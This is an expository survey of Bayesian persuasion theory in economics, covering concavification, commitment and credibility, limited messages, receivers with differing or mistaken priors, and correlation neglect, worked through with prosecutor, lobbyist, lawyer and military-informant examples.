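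This geometry dates from the 1960s. Kamenica recounts that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists between 1966 and 1968, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One concern was that the Americans' conduct in arms control talks might reveal information about their arsenal to the Russians. In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players with directly opposed interests repeat a game forever, and only one of them knows which of two games they are playing. The payoffs from his early moves don't affect his long-run average, so those moves matter only for what they reveal. Choosing how much to reveal is mathematically equivalent to the prosecutor's problem, and Aumann and Maschler solved it by "concavification", their name for taking the concave closure. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit this work. Their own contribution was to treat the choice of information as a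 separate step, after which economists began to apply the idea outside the theory of repeated games.

The graph shows the answer directly only when there are two or three states. With more states, the sender's problem can be very hard. Kamenica reports a proof by Dughmi and Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is, in general, #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult counting problems.

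### Recommendations in place of evidence

The prosecutor needs only two messages, however many results an investigation could produce. This follows from a version of the revelation principle, which says that a sender loses nothing by sending only recommendations that the receiver follows. Suppose an investigation leaves the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty at 0, 0.5 or 0.9, with probabilities 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. She convicts after either of the higher two results, so 44 percent of the time. Now suppose the prosecutor replaces those two results with the single message "convict". Her belief after that message is the weighted average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is about 0.68. She still convicts, and every defendant's chance of conviction is unchanged.

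The general proof uses the same step. If an action is optimal after each of several messages, it is also optimal after a single message that merges them, because its expected advantage over any alternative is then a weighted average of its advantages after the separate messages. The sender can therefore merge all the messages that lead to the same action.

The revelation principle takes its name from mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of a game. There, people already have private information, and the designer loses nothing by asking them to report it. In persuasion, the designer chooses what information the receiver will get. The proof merges messages that lead to the same action, and it relies on Bayes' rule, which makes the belief after the merged message a weighted average of the beliefs it replaces. A receiver who updates in some other way may not respond to the merged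 message as she did to the separate ones.

### When the sender gains

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions for the sender to gain from persuasion that can be checked without drawing V. They say there is "information the sender would share" if there is some belief that the sender, if he privately held it, would rather pass on than let the receiver act on the prior. The sender cannot gain without such information. When it exists, he gains if the receiver's best action at the prior beats every other action by at least some fixed positive amount.

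The proof of the second part starts with a belief that the sender would share. Because of the margin, the receiver still takes her default action at some belief just on the opposite side of the prior. The sender can use a signal that leads to one of these two beliefs, with probabilities that make them average to the prior. The first belief gives him a better result, and the second gives him the action he would have got anyway. For example, a prosecutor could move the judge from 0.3 either up to 0.5 or down to 0.29, where the judge would still acquit. He would win about 5 convictions per 100, and could win more by lowering the lower belief from 0.29 to 0.

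When the receiver has a finite number of actions, the margin exists at almost every prior. When her actions vary continuously, as when a politician sets a tax rate, there is never a margin, and whether the sender gains depends on the shape of v. He cannot gain by revealing information if v is concave, and does best to reveal everything if it is convex.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can commission a study. The best policy for society is an unknown number ω, and the politician sets the policy equal to her estimate of it. The lobbyist's favourite policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is more extreme than any possible value of ω and α is the weight he gives to ω. His expected payoff, as a function of the politician's estimate m, is (2α − 1)m² plus terms whose average no study can change. This is convex if α is above ½, so he commissions a study that reveals everything, and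 concave if α is below ½, so he commissions none. The extremeness of ω* doesn't affect his choice, because ω* appears only in the terms whose average is fixed.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, whereas the lobbyist in their example never wants a slanted study. To explain the difference, they suggest that the intended audience is not fully rational, that lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs in the example are wrong.

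### What the best signal looks like

Two features of the prosecutor's investigation hold much more generally. First, when the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. If some guilty defendants produced i, the prosecutor could change the investigation so that they produced g, which would make g both more frequent and more convincing. Second, whenever the receiver is less than certain of the state, she is indifferent between two actions. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after g, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent defendants produce g without losing any convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow have to exclude some coincidental payoffs to prove the second feature. It can fail if the receiver has private information, because the sender then cannot tell exactly which beliefs make her indifferent.

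Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both features with a car salesman. The salesman does best by telling some customers that the car is wrong for them, which makes the others just confident enough to buy. Like the judge, the customers end up no better off than if they had learned nothing.

A more demanding receiver gets better evidence. If the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation would flag one innocent defendant in 21 and win 33 convictions per 100 defendants. If the threshold were 0.4, closer to what the prosecutor wants, he would provide weaker evidence and win 75. At 0.3 he would provide none. Bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can therefore reduce the information the receiver gets, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk closer interests help the receiver.

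### When only the average matters

In many applications the receiver's action depends only on her expected value of the state. Suppose that the quality of a car, for a given buyer, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She buys if she expects a quality of at least 0.75, and the seller wants only to make the sale. Although there are infinitely many states, we can plot the seller's payoff against expected quality alone. The payoff is 0 below 0.75 and 1 from there on. The graph has the same shape as the prosecutor's, and its concave closure at the prior average of 0.5 has a height of 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3.

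Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this simple graph correctly shows whether the sender can gain at all, but its height is only an upper bound on his payoff. To sell two thirds of the time, the seller would have to leave the buyer expecting a quality of exactly 0 in the remaining third of cases, which is impossible because quality is 0 less often than that. The best he can do is to tell her only whether quality is above 0.5. If it is, she expects 0.75 and buys, so he makes the sale half the time.

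Kamenica and Gentzkow's counterexample has three states, −1, 0 and 1. The receiver's action equals her expected state, and the sender's payoff is the square of her action. The concave closure of his payoff as a function of her expected state is 1 everywhere, because he would get 1 if she always became certain of one of the two extreme states. But no signal can make her certain of either when the state is 0. If the three states are equally likely, his best expected payoff is 2/3, which he gets by revealing the state.

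In both examples, the simple graph requires only that the receiver's estimates average to the right number, while Bayes-plausibility requires that her whole beliefs average to the prior. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows which distributions of estimates a signal can produce. Let G(x) be the probability that the buyer's estimate is at most x, and let c(x) be the area under G from 0 to x. If she learns nothing, c(x) is 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. If she learns everything, c(x) is x²/2. A signal can produce a function c exactly when c is convex and lies between these two. The seller's chance of a sale is 1 minus the slope of c just to the left of 0.75. The smallest slope that fits between the two curves is 0.5, which confirms that he cannot sell more than half the time.

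In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, Dworczak and Martini (2019) use prices to find solutions, treating the sender as a shopper who buys posterior beliefs with the prior as the budget. In the car example, let the price of an estimate x be 0 up to 0.5 and 4(x − 0.5) above that. The price of an estimate is never less than its value to the seller. The price is also convex, so pooling several qualities into one estimate never raises the average price. The chance of a sale therefore cannot exceed the average price over all qualities, which is 0.5.

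The best signal can be more complex than a single cutoff. In a product recommendation example from *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026), the seller's best policy pools products into infinitely many separate groups.

### How much depends on commitment

The prosecutor would like to report g in the 40 cases out of 100 that end in i. If he could, his reports would be cheap talk and the judge would acquit everyone.

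Besides the legal duty to disclose evidence and published grading policies, Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical research, where the main journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. In other cases the receiver watches the evidence being produced, as when a soft drink maker holds a public taste test. The sender also has no reason to gather more evidence once he has a result. After g the prosecutor has his conviction, and after i no further test can help him. The argument is weaker for evidence he did not plan, because he would have to report an unexpected witness even if the testimony spoiled his case.

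Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than he gets under commitment. So no prosecutor, with or without commitment, can get this judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender whose commitment sometimes fails. He announces a rule for how his report will depend on the state. With some probability, which they call his credibility, the report follows this rule. Otherwise, he sees the state and chooses the report himself. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

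Suppose the prosecutor's credibility is 0.8. In the other 20 percent of cases he always reports g. He can offset this by announcing a stricter investigation that flags only 2/7 of innocent defendants. The share of innocent defendants who receive g is then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, as before, and he still wins 60 convictions. When his credibility is 4/7, he has to announce an investigation that never flags an innocent person. Below 4/7, even that investigation is not enough, and his convictions drop straight from 60 to 0.

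Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that in every problem where commitment benefits the sender, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. It almost never occurs right at full credibility, so the standard solution usually still holds when there is a small doubt about the sender's honesty.

When the sender tampers and picks the message himself, he picks one that gives him the highest payoff, so no message in use can give him more. Lipnowski and colleagues' general solution therefore caps v at that payoff before taking its concave closure.

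Weaker credibility can also help the receiver. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least ¾, nothing if it is below ¼, and 1 otherwise.

| Credibility | Best report for the leader | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
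|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three times in four | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Always right, unless the leader interferes | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | Uninformative | 1 | 1/4 |

When the leader has full credibility, she hides some bad news, so the firm still makes a small investment after an unfavourable report. When her credibility falls to 2/3, she has to release all the bad news to make the good news believable, and the firm benefits. The judge never benefits from lower credibility, because even at full credibility the prosecutor's best investigation leaves her certain that the defendant is innocent whenever the result is bad for the prosecutor.

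Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove commitment altogether. The sender privately runs tests, up to a limit that the receiver does not know, and then chooses which results to show her, but he cannot forge them. Arieli and Stewart prove that there is still an equilibrium in which he does as well as under full commitment, if he can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" action, one that he never prefers to the actions she takes under commitment. The second condition always holds when he cares only about her action.

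The prosecutor repeats one test as often as he can and shows the judge a single positive result if he has one. Suppose he can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that he can run another. He then needs a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/11 of the innocent ones. After all the tests, 3/7 of innocent defendants have at least one positive result, so he again wins 60 convictions. A judge who thought the prosecutor had run the test only once would put the probability of guilt at 0.61 after a positive result. The judge in Arieli and Stewart's model knows how often the prosecutor is likely to have repeated the test and puts the probability at 0.5.

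The prosecutor would fall short of 60 if there were any chance that he could run no test at all, because he would sometimes have nothing to show against a guilty defendant. There may also be other equilibria in which he does worse. Arieli and Stewart report that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) found conditions under which the sender cannot reach the commitment payoff, using a model in which he runs his tests one after another and a stricter notion of equilibrium.

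### Too few messages

In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019, last revised June 2026), Aybas and Turkel study a sender who can use at most k messages, as when a bank grades borrowers on a short scale or a school reduces months of work to a letter. The sender's best payoff is the highest value at the prior that he can reach by taking a weighted average of at most k points on the graph of v. A cap of two or more makes no difference to the prosecutor, who needs only two messages.

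Suppose instead that there are four suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty, with prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The judge convicts a suspect only if she is at least 80 percent sure of his guilt, and the prosecutor wants somebody convicted. With two messages, the best he can do is to accuse the first suspect in half of all cases, with a posterior of 0.8, and get an acquittal in the rest. With three messages, he can accuse each of the first three suspects and spread the cases in which the fourth is guilty among them in proportion to their priors. Every accusation then has a posterior of 0.9, so the judge always convicts and a fourth message would not help him.

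Aybas and Turkel prove a limit on the value of an extra message that applies to every persuasion problem. If the sender's worst possible payoff is 0, going from k messages to k + 1 raises his best payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its previous value. A third message can at most triple his payoff, and a twelfth can raise it by at most a fifth. To prove this, they take the best signal with k + 1 messages and merge two of them. The merged signal has k messages, so it cannot beat the best k-message signal. Averaging over all possible pairs gives the limit.

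### What the receiver has to get right

The receiver in all these models shares the sender's prior, knows how the messages arise and applies Bayes' rule. The proofs use each of these assumptions. If her prior differed from the sender's, the same message would leave them with different beliefs. A judge who started from 0.1, for example, would put the probability of guilt at only 0.21 after g, and the prosecutor's best investigation would win no convictions. If she misunderstood the signal, her posteriors would not be the ones he had designed. If she did not follow Bayes' rule, her posteriors need not average to the prior, and the concave closure of v would no longer give his best payoff.

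Under these assumptions, a receiver never loses, on average, by listening. Evidence that attempts at persuasion systematically harm people would therefore cast doubt on the assumptions, and Kamenica and Gentzkow write that limited rationality may be the reason for any such harm.

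## Receivers with a different or wrong prior, from 2016

A prosecutor can persuade a judge who does not share his prior, but he has to design the investigation around her beliefs instead of his own. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show this in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, where the sender and receiver know that their priors differ and neither revises their own prior on learning the other's. Both assign positive probability to every state, apply Bayes' rule and agree on how likely each message is in each state.

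### From the sender's posterior to the receiver's

Let p(ω) be the sender's prior for state ω and q(ω) his posterior after message s, and let p′(ω) and q′(ω) be the receiver's. Bayes' rule gives q(ω) = σ(s | ω)p(ω) ÷ τ(s), where τ(s) is the probability the sender gives to the message. Therefore

σ(s | ω) = τ(s) × q(ω) ÷ p(ω).

The receiver's posterior is proportional to σ(s | ω)p′(ω). Since τ(s) is the same in every state, it cancels, and her posterior is proportional to q(ω) multiplied by the ratio of the two priors, r(ω) = p′(ω) ÷ p(ω). Scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives

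q′(ω) = q(ω)r(ω) ÷ Σ q(ω)r(ω), with the sum taken over all states.

Suppose the prosecutor's prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.2. The ratio of the judge's prior to the prosecutor's is then 2/3 for guilt and 8/7 for innocence. After a positive result from the forensic test described earlier, the prosecutor's posterior is 0.72. Reweighting gives 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.48 for guilt and 0.28 × 8/7 = 0.32 for innocence, so the judge's posterior is 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.6. She would hold the same belief after any other message that left the prosecutor at 0.72, because the formula uses only the two priors and the prosecutor's posterior. If the prosecutor's prior is the true one, the formula is a distortion function, which maps the correct posterior to the one the receiver actually holds.

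Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to persuade. He chooses a distribution of his own posteriors that averages to his prior, and this determines the receiver's posteriors. To find his best payoff, he can use the formula to work out what she will do at each of his posteriors, plot his resulting payoff, and take the concave closure of that graph at his prior. He still needs no more messages than there are actions or states.

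In the table the true rate of guilt is 0.3. The judge with a prior of 0.2 reaches 0.5 when the prosecutor's posterior is 12/19, or about 0.63. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so the concave closure at 0.3 is 0.3 ÷ (12/19) = 0.475, and he wins 47.5 percent of cases. The judge with a prior of 0.4 reaches 0.5 when the prosecutor's posterior is only 9/23, or about 0.39, so the prosecutor wins 76.7 percent of cases.

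| Judge's prior | Share of innocent people flagged | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 3/7 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 76.7 | 53.3 |

Without evidence, all three judges would acquit everyone and be right 70 times in 100. The judge who underestimates guilt gains from the prosecutor's evidence, because he has to make it more accurate to convince her. The judge who overestimates guilt ends up with worse verdicts than if the prosecutor had never investigated, which could not happen if her prior were correct.

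### When disagreement is the only reason to persuade

The prosecutor can gain by persuading even a judge who shares his prior. Alonso and Câmara ask whether disagreement can make persuasion worthwhile when it would otherwise be useless. In their leading example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals her estimate of the project's benefit, θ. If they share a prior, no pilot study can raise her effort on average, because her estimates after the study average to her estimate before it.

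A politician who is more optimistic than the bureaucrat has a reason to run a pilot, because he expects the results to make the bureaucrat more optimistic. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior. In the forensic test example, the prosecutor expects the posterior of the judge whose prior is 0.2 to average 0.225 after the test, and 0.3 if the truth is fully revealed.

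It would seem to follow that a politician should keep quiet if the bureaucrat is already more enthusiastic than he is. Alonso and Câmara's numbers show otherwise:

| Benefit θ | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior | Politician's ÷ bureaucrat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The bureaucrat expects the benefit θ to be 1.7, and the politician expects it to be 1.1. If a pilot revealed θ exactly, the politician would expect her effort to fall from 1.7 to 1.1. The best pilot reveals only whether θ is 1.5. Her effort falls to 1.5 if it is, and otherwise rises to 1.83, because she keeps the relative odds of 1 and 2 from her prior. She gives a probability of 0.6 to θ not being 1.5, so she expects her effort to average 1.7. The politician puts that probability at 0.9, so he expects an average of 1.8.

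To see where the gain comes from, suppose a pilot has two results that the bureaucrat considers equally likely. One raises her probabilities for the extreme values 1 and 2, the other raises her probability for 1.5, and both leave her estimate at 1.7. The politician thinks the first result is more likely than she does, because he gives far more weight to θ = 1. If the pilot is changed slightly so that the first result raises her estimate a little and the second lowers it by the same amount, she expects her estimate to stay the same on average, while he expects it to rise.

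The last column of the table shows when such a pilot exists. If the sender always wants a higher action and his payoff is linear or concave in it, he gains nothing from persuasion under a shared prior. When the priors differ, he gains exactly when the points on a plot of the ratio of the two priors against θ do not all lie on one downward-sloping line. With two states, the two points always lie on a line, so he gains only if he is more optimistic than the receiver. With three or more states, the points fall on a line only by coincidence.

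Alonso and Câmara prove a more general result for a receiver whose action equals her estimate of the state. If there are at least three states and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with her action and responds to small changes in it, he gains from persuasion at almost every pair of priors. The result does not cover the judge's case, because she has only two verdicts and the prosecutor's payoff jumps between them.

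Smooth payoffs include those of a sender who wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. For example, a political newcomer sets a platform equal to his estimate of what voters want, and an incumbent hopes he gets it wrong. The incumbent's expected payoff after each message is the squared gap between their estimates plus the variance of the incumbent's belief. Any information lowers the variance on average, which hurts the incumbent. But at almost every pair of priors, some signal widens the gap enough to make up for this loss.

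The result may also explain why industry studies often seem slanted, although the lobbyist in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model never wants a slanted study. Alonso and Câmara suggest that lobbyists and politicians hold different priors. The lobbyist then almost always gains from some study, and his best study often reveals only part of the truth. If his payoff is concave, he will also think results that favour him are more likely than the politician does.

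### Evidence the receiver thought impossible

The reweighting formula fails if the receiver gives some state a probability of zero. She will then attribute any evidence to the other states as long as one of them could have produced it. If none could, applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, studies senders who face such receivers. In the simplest version of the model, the receiver has a theory of which states are possible and a second theory in reserve. She updates the first by Bayes' rule after any evidence it allows for, however unlikely. If the evidence is impossible under the first theory, she updates the second instead.

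The sender can therefore either hide a state that the receiver has ruled out or surprise her with it. An earlier version of the article, *Hide or Surprise?* (2015), illustrates the choice with a lawyer seeking damages for a client. The true damage is $0, $1, $2 or $3, to which the lawyer assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge thinks that only $0 and $2 are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but would adopt the lawyer's prior if she saw evidence that her own rules out. She wants to award the exact damage, while the lawyer wants the largest possible award. He commits to an investigation and must disclose its result. His best plan works as follows in 100 cases.

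| Cases | What the evidence shows | What the judge believes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of $0 | There was no damage | $0 for certain | $0 |
| 15 of $0 and 15 of $2 | The damage is $0 or $2 | Each equally likely | $2 |
| 30 of $1 | The damage is $1 or, very rarely, $2 | $2 for certain | $2 |
| 10 of $1 and 10 of $3 | The damage is $1 or $3 | Each equally likely | $3 |

The first two rows are the familiar prosecutor's investigation. In the third row the lawyer hides the $1 cases. The evidence would almost never arise from a $2 loss, but the judge has ruled out $1, so she reads it as proof of $2. Galperti compares this with confirmatory bias, in which people interpret inconclusive evidence as support for what they already think.

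In the fourth row the lawyer surprises the judge. He wants her to learn about the $3 cases, since hiding them would bring only $2. He also adds ten $1 cases, which makes her less sure of $3 but produces that award twice as often. The average award is $1.80. It would be $1.60 if he always hid the states she had ruled out and $1.50 if he never did. (He can only approach $1.80, because hiding requires that a $2 loss should sometimes produce the same evidence, and he wants this to happen as rarely as possible.)

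Galperti's general condition for the sender to surprise the receiver is that, at some belief he could hold after disproving her theory, her reaction gives him a higher payoff than he could get by hiding all the states he still thinks possible. He never hides a state if proving it would give him at least as high a payoff.

The outcome also depends on the receiver's reserve theories. In the online appendix to the 2019 article, Galperti gives her several, which she tries in order until one allows for the evidence. Suppose the judge's second theory allowed for $1 but not $3, and she turned to the lawyer's prior only if that theory failed too. She would then take any evidence that fitted both amounts to mean $1. The lawyer would have to prove each $3 loss on its own, and his average would fall to $1.70. If the second theory allowed for $3 but not $1, he could pass off every $1 loss as a $3 loss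 and average $2.10.

The sender's payoff can also differ sharply between a receiver's prior of zero and a prior of one in a million. Galperti's appendix gives an example with two equally likely states, in which the sender gains only if the receiver becomes unsure between them. If the receiver gives the second state any positive probability, however small, the sender can design evidence strong enough to make her unsure, and he earns about ½. If she gives it zero, evidence either leaves her certain of the first state or makes her certain of the second, and he earns nothing. By contrast, the prosecutor's convictions fall towards 30 per 100 as the judge's prior of guilt falls towards zero. At zero he can still win 30 by producing evidence that no innocent person could produce, provided that the judge's reserve theory admits guilt.

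### Two facts treated as unrelated

A receiver who knows how common each of two facts is can also have the wrong prior, because she overlooks how often they occur together. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a company deciding whether to build a factory. The company cares only whether the project is profitable, and the consultant it hires cares only whether the project is sustainable. Each gets 1 if the decision is right by its own standard and 0 otherwise. The company knows that 30 percent of projects are profitable and 35 percent are sustainable, but it assumes that profitability and sustainability are independent.

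| Type of project | True probability | Company's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Sustainable, makes a loss | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Unsustainable but profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Unsustainable, makes a loss | 0.50 | 0.455 |

The company and the consultant want the same decision for the first and last types, so the consultant always recommends it. He would also like to recommend every sustainable project that makes a loss, but the company continues only if it thinks a recommended project is at least as likely to be profitable as not. To meet that condition, he has to recommend some profitable projects that are unsustainable.

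If the company had the right prior, the consultant would need to recommend only a third of the unsustainable profitable projects. His expected payoff would be 0.95 and the company's 0.70, which is also what it gets by rejecting everything. The naive company underestimates how many sustainable projects are profitable, so he has to recommend 72 percent of the unsustainable profitable ones. His payoff falls to 0.892 and the company's rises to 0.758. The company's mistake works the same way as that of the judge who underestimates guilt.

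Senkov and Kerman prove that the mistake helps the receiver if it makes the states in which the two sides agree seem rarer than they are, and harms the receiver if it makes those states seem more common. In some cases neither side's payoff changes. When the consultant and the company disagree about a project, any decision satisfies exactly one of them, so whatever the consultant gains, the company loses.

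In this example, profitable projects are more often sustainable than they would be if the two traits were independent. Suppose instead that they were less often sustainable, with the same overall rates but only 6 percent of projects both sustainable and profitable. The company's prior would be the same, and it would now overestimate how often it agrees with the consultant. By Senkov and Kerman's formulas, the consultant would get 0.834, compared with 0.77 if the company knew the truth. The company would get 0.636, less than the 0.70 it would get by rejecting every project unread.

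The company is wrong about the states themselves, but it fully understands the consultant's recommendations. Economists have studied a different mistake more, in which receivers neglect a relation between signals.

### Error or disagreement

The sender acts the same way whether the receiver's prior is mistaken or merely different, because he chooses his signal using his own prior and his forecast of her response. Alonso and Câmara can therefore leave open which prior, if either, is right. They regard disagreement as natural where no records would settle the matter, and they point out that Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior but not which one to start from. Galperti finds it natural to think of the sender as an expert whose theory is correct, but the analysis requires only that the sender believes it is correct.

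Whether the receiver is better off depends on whose prior is correct. Senkov and Kerman state that the consultant's prior is correct and use it to evaluate the company's payoff. For the judge whose prior probability of guilt is 0.4, the prosecutor's evidence reduces correct verdicts from 70 to 53 in 100 if the true rate of guilt is 0.3. If the true rate is 0.4, she is right 60 times in 100 with or without the evidence. By her own prior, she never expects the evidence to make her worse off, so she has no reason to refuse it. An outsider who wants to protect her from it must be confident of knowing the odds better than she does.

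A judge who hears many such cases could discover that her prior is wrong. Under the investigation designed for her, the judge who starts at 0.4 expects 80 convictions in every 100 cases, but about 77 occur. The judge who starts at 0.2 expects 40 under hers, but an average of 47.5 occur. The gap would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after nearly 600 cases for the first judge and about 170 for the second. The first judge, whom the error harms, would therefore take much longer to notice it.

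This kind of learning also requires both sides to agree on what the evidence means. When two people see the same message, agree on how it arises and are judging which of two states is true, their beliefs move in the same direction. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) note that shared evidence can drive rational people further apart if they hold several connected beliefs and differ in the background assumptions they use to weigh it. More data may then fail to show which of them is wrong.

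## Receivers who count correlated evidence as independent, from 2018

*Correlation neglect* means treating several pieces of evidence as independent when they are not. The judge did this by mistaking two reports of one forensic result for two tests, and so put the probability of guilt at 0.94 instead of 0.72. Laboratory subjects often make the same mistake. A sender can exploit it without misstating anything, by controlling when the reports agree while keeping each one as accurate as the receiver thinks it is.

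Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2018), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, first applied this idea to a media owner who coordinates the news across several outlets. In December 2018 they used the same title for a general model in which a sender can use any number of signals. They proved that as the number of signals grows, the sender can lead the receiver to almost any belief he likes, and to a different one in each state. They published this full manipulation theorem separately in 2022, with more careful conditions on payoffs.

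### Multiplying the evidence

The sender commits to m signals and to the way their results depend on one another in each state. The receiver knows how accurate each signal is, and if she saw only one she would update correctly. Let p(ω) be the prior and μᵢ(ω) the correct posterior after signal i alone. Her belief in state ω after seeing all m results is proportional to

μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) ÷ p(ω)ᵐ⁻¹,

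which she scales so that her beliefs add up to 1. The division is there because each posterior already contains the prior once. A product of m posteriors contains it m times, and it should count only once.

With two states, odds are easier to work with. A positive forensic result is six times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. The judge starts with odds of 3 to 7. One positive report raises them to 18 to 7, and a second raises them to 108 to 7, a probability of 0.94.

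The formula is correct for independent reports, and it gives the same answer for correlated ones because it does not depend on how the sender has correlated them. The correct posterior does depend on this, so no distortion function maps the correct posterior to the receiver's belief, and the sender cannot in general find his best policy by taking a concave closure.

### The judge and the copied report

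Levy and colleagues cite a story from the First Book of Kings as an early case of coordinated messages. The prophet Nathan sends Bathsheba to remind King David of his promise that Solomon will succeed him, and arranges to come in while she is still speaking and confirm her words. Our prosecutor can also coordinate messages by running one investigation and filing the result several times, as if it came from separate investigations.

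With a single report, the message g has to multiply the odds of guilt by 7/3 to win a conviction. If the prosecutor files two copies, the judge treats them as independent and multiplies by the same factor twice, so each copy needs a factor of √(7/3), or about 1.53. The prosecutor can therefore flag every guilty defendant and √(3/7) of the innocent ones, about 65 percent. With m copies, he can flag a share (3/7)^(1/m) of the innocent defendants.

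| Copies filed | Innocent people flagged | Convictions per 100 | Correct probability of guilt after g | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 2 | 65% | 75.8 | 0.40 | 54.2 |
| 5 | 84% | 89.1 | 0.34 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 92% | 94.3 | 0.32 | 35.7 |

In every row the judge thinks that the probability of guilt after g is 0.5. She would be right 70 times in 100 if she ignored the reports. Two copies help the prosecutor about as much as having a judge whose prior is 0.4 instead of 0.3. He cannot make a judge's prior more wrong, but he can always file another copy, and he approaches full persuasion as the number of copies grows.

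The judge's beliefs also no longer average to her prior. With two copies, her belief is 0.5 in 75.8 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.38. Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with just two signals can push the receiver's average belief in any direction. To raise it, he sends mildly good news often and very bad news rarely. Repetition strengthens both, but very bad news already leaves the belief so low that it can't fall much further. They also show that when the prosecutor has two signals, he can't win more convictions than he does by copying.

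A judge who kept records could catch the prosecutor fairly quickly. If the two reports were independent, one would clear the defendant and the other would flag him in about 32 cases out of 100, but she never sees them disagree. After ten cases without a disagreement, she could work out that independent reports would agree that often only about 2 percent of the time. She can't do this in the model, because she decides one case and never questions independence.

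### A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong

The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. Making the receiver believe the opposite of the truth is harder, because the sender must move her in different directions in different states. Levy and colleagues explain the theorem using a sender who wants this, whom they call "evil".

As a setting for their example, suppose an attack is equally likely to come from the east or the west. A general sends her whole army to one side if she is at least two thirds sure the attack will come there, and otherwise divides it. The enemy controls all her informants and wants the army on the wrong side. Each informant names one side, and the general knows how often each is right.

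With one informant, the enemy can fool her a third of the time, because a report must be right twice as often as it is wrong to make her two-thirds sure. With two informants who always agree, she counts the same report twice, so each needs to be right only 58.6 percent of the time and the enemy can fool her the other 41.4 percent. Adding more informants who always agree brings that share closer to one half, but never reaches it, because a report must be right more often than wrong to move her towards the side it names, however many times she counts it.

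He can reach one half with three informants by making them disagree. The first two rows of the table give the probability of each combination of reports.

| | All three name east | Two name east, one west | Two name west, one east | All three name west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from the east | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Attack from the west | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| General's probability of east | 8/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
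| Correct probability of east | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each informant is right two times in three overall, always when all three agree and a third of the time when they don't. When they disagree, the general cancels one report for the east against one for the west, and the remaining report leaves her two-thirds sure of the wrong side. A general who understood the arrangement would trust her informants when they agreed and believe the odd one out when they didn't, so she would never be wrong.

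The single truthful report in each misleading set does the enemy little harm and keeps up that informant's record, so he can send fewer entirely truthful sets. With ten informants who are each right 60 percent of the time, he has all ten name the correct side in a third of cases. In the other two thirds, four name the correct side and six the wrong one, which makes the general 69 percent sure of the wrong side, slightly more than he needs. If each informant were right only 58.6 percent of the time, the same pattern would fool her in 69 percent of cases instead of 67. With 100 informants, the same method fools her in 89 percent of cases.

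### Why success becomes almost certain

Two effects combine here, the first of which is amplification. The general thinks her informants' errors are independent, so she expects them to cancel out and treats a small surplus of reports on one side as strong evidence. With 100 informants who are each right 52.9 percent of the time, 53 reports against 47 are enough to make her two thirds sure.

The second is negative correlation, which means that some reports are right when others are wrong. Very accurate reports leave little room for it, since two informants who are never wrong cannot disagree. Reports barely better than a coin toss are wrong almost half the time, so the enemy can nearly always arrange the mixture he wants. Because of amplification, even these weak reports influence the general.

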